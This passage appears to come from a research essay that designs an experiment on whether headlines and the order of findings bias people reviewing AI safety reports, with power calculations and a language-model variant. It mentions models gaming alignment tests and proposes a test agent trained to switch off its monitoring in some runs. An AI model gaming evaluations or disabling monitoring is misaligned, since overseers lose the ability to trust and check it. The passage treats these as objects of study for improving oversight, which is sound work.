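To test whether any of this improves decisions, researchers need a case with a known answer, which real releases rarely provide. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and that good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game them.

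Researchers could instead create cases where the right decision is known by training two versions of a small agent, one that switches off monitoring in 5% of runs under certain conditions and one that almost never does. They would run the same tests on both and write a 15-page report on each, with three reassuring findings and three worrying ones. The right decision is to reject the flawed agent and approve the sound one. A few experts with unlimited time should first confirm that the reports contain enough evidence to tell the agents apart.

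Each participant would read both reports, in random order. The experiment needs both because a headline that made people approve every agent would seem to improve their decisions if the test included only the sound agent, and to worsen them if it included only the flawed one.

The headline would be "very low risk" for both agents. It would appear first, last or not at all, in which case neutral text would replace it. Within each condition, half of the participants would read the reassuring findings first and half would read the worrying ones first, which makes six groups. Everyone would learn that a computer had chosen the order and that the headline's author had seen only the findings in the report. Neither the order nor the headline would then add any information, so any effect they had on people's decisions would be a mistake. A second version without this explanation would be closer to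 real life.

Participants would decide whether to approve or reject only at the end, because asking for ratings along the way can strengthen recency effects. They would then estimate the probability that the agent switches off monitoring in more than 1% of runs and name the findings that mattered most to them. Finally, they would decide again with a third option, release with extra safeguards. This option might keep the order effect from showing in their decisions, as the option of a qualified report seems to have done for the Spanish auditors.

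The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose 40% of readers would approve the flawed agent without a headline, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55%. The standard formula for the number of people in each headline condition is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.55. The researchers plan to compare headline-first and headline-last each with no headline, so they run each test at the 2.5% level to keep the overall risk of a false alarm to 5%. That makes z₁ 2.24. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, z₂ is 0.84.

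n = 9.5 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 206

The three headline conditions need 618 people, or 103 in each of the six groups. If one in ten fails attention checks, the researchers should recruit about 690. A sample of 618 could also detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between the two orders of findings. But it would be far too small to show whether a headline changes the effect of order, because detecting a 15-point change in that effect takes about four times as many people, or nearly 2,500.

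A fourth condition would test the review procedure. Another 206 people would record a decision and their reasons, then see the headline and have the chance to revise. The extra comparison would require slightly larger groups in every condition. If these people's final decisions were no better than those of people who saw the headline first, the procedure's only benefit would be the locked entry. If people who saw no headline made more mistakes about both agents, that would be good evidence that readers need a summary.

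Recruiting 690 working safety reviewers is probably impossible, so most participants would have to be people such as auditors, compliance staff and machine learning students. A smaller study could have each specialist read one report with a headline and a comparable one without. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.5, about 125 specialists would be enough to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in estimated probability, roughly the effect of spin on cancer clinicians. Comparing two separate groups would require about 250 people in each.

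The same materials would work for language models. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) has already put language models through an experiment in which 522 people had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label. Running a model is cheap, but 1,000 runs on one report only show how the model responds to that report. A better design would use six versions of each of 60 reports on different agents, with 10 runs per version, for a total of 3,600 runs per model. This would be enough to detect an average shift of about 0.36 standard deviations across reports. In the experiment with Chinese news headlines, the shift among the human raters was 0.68.
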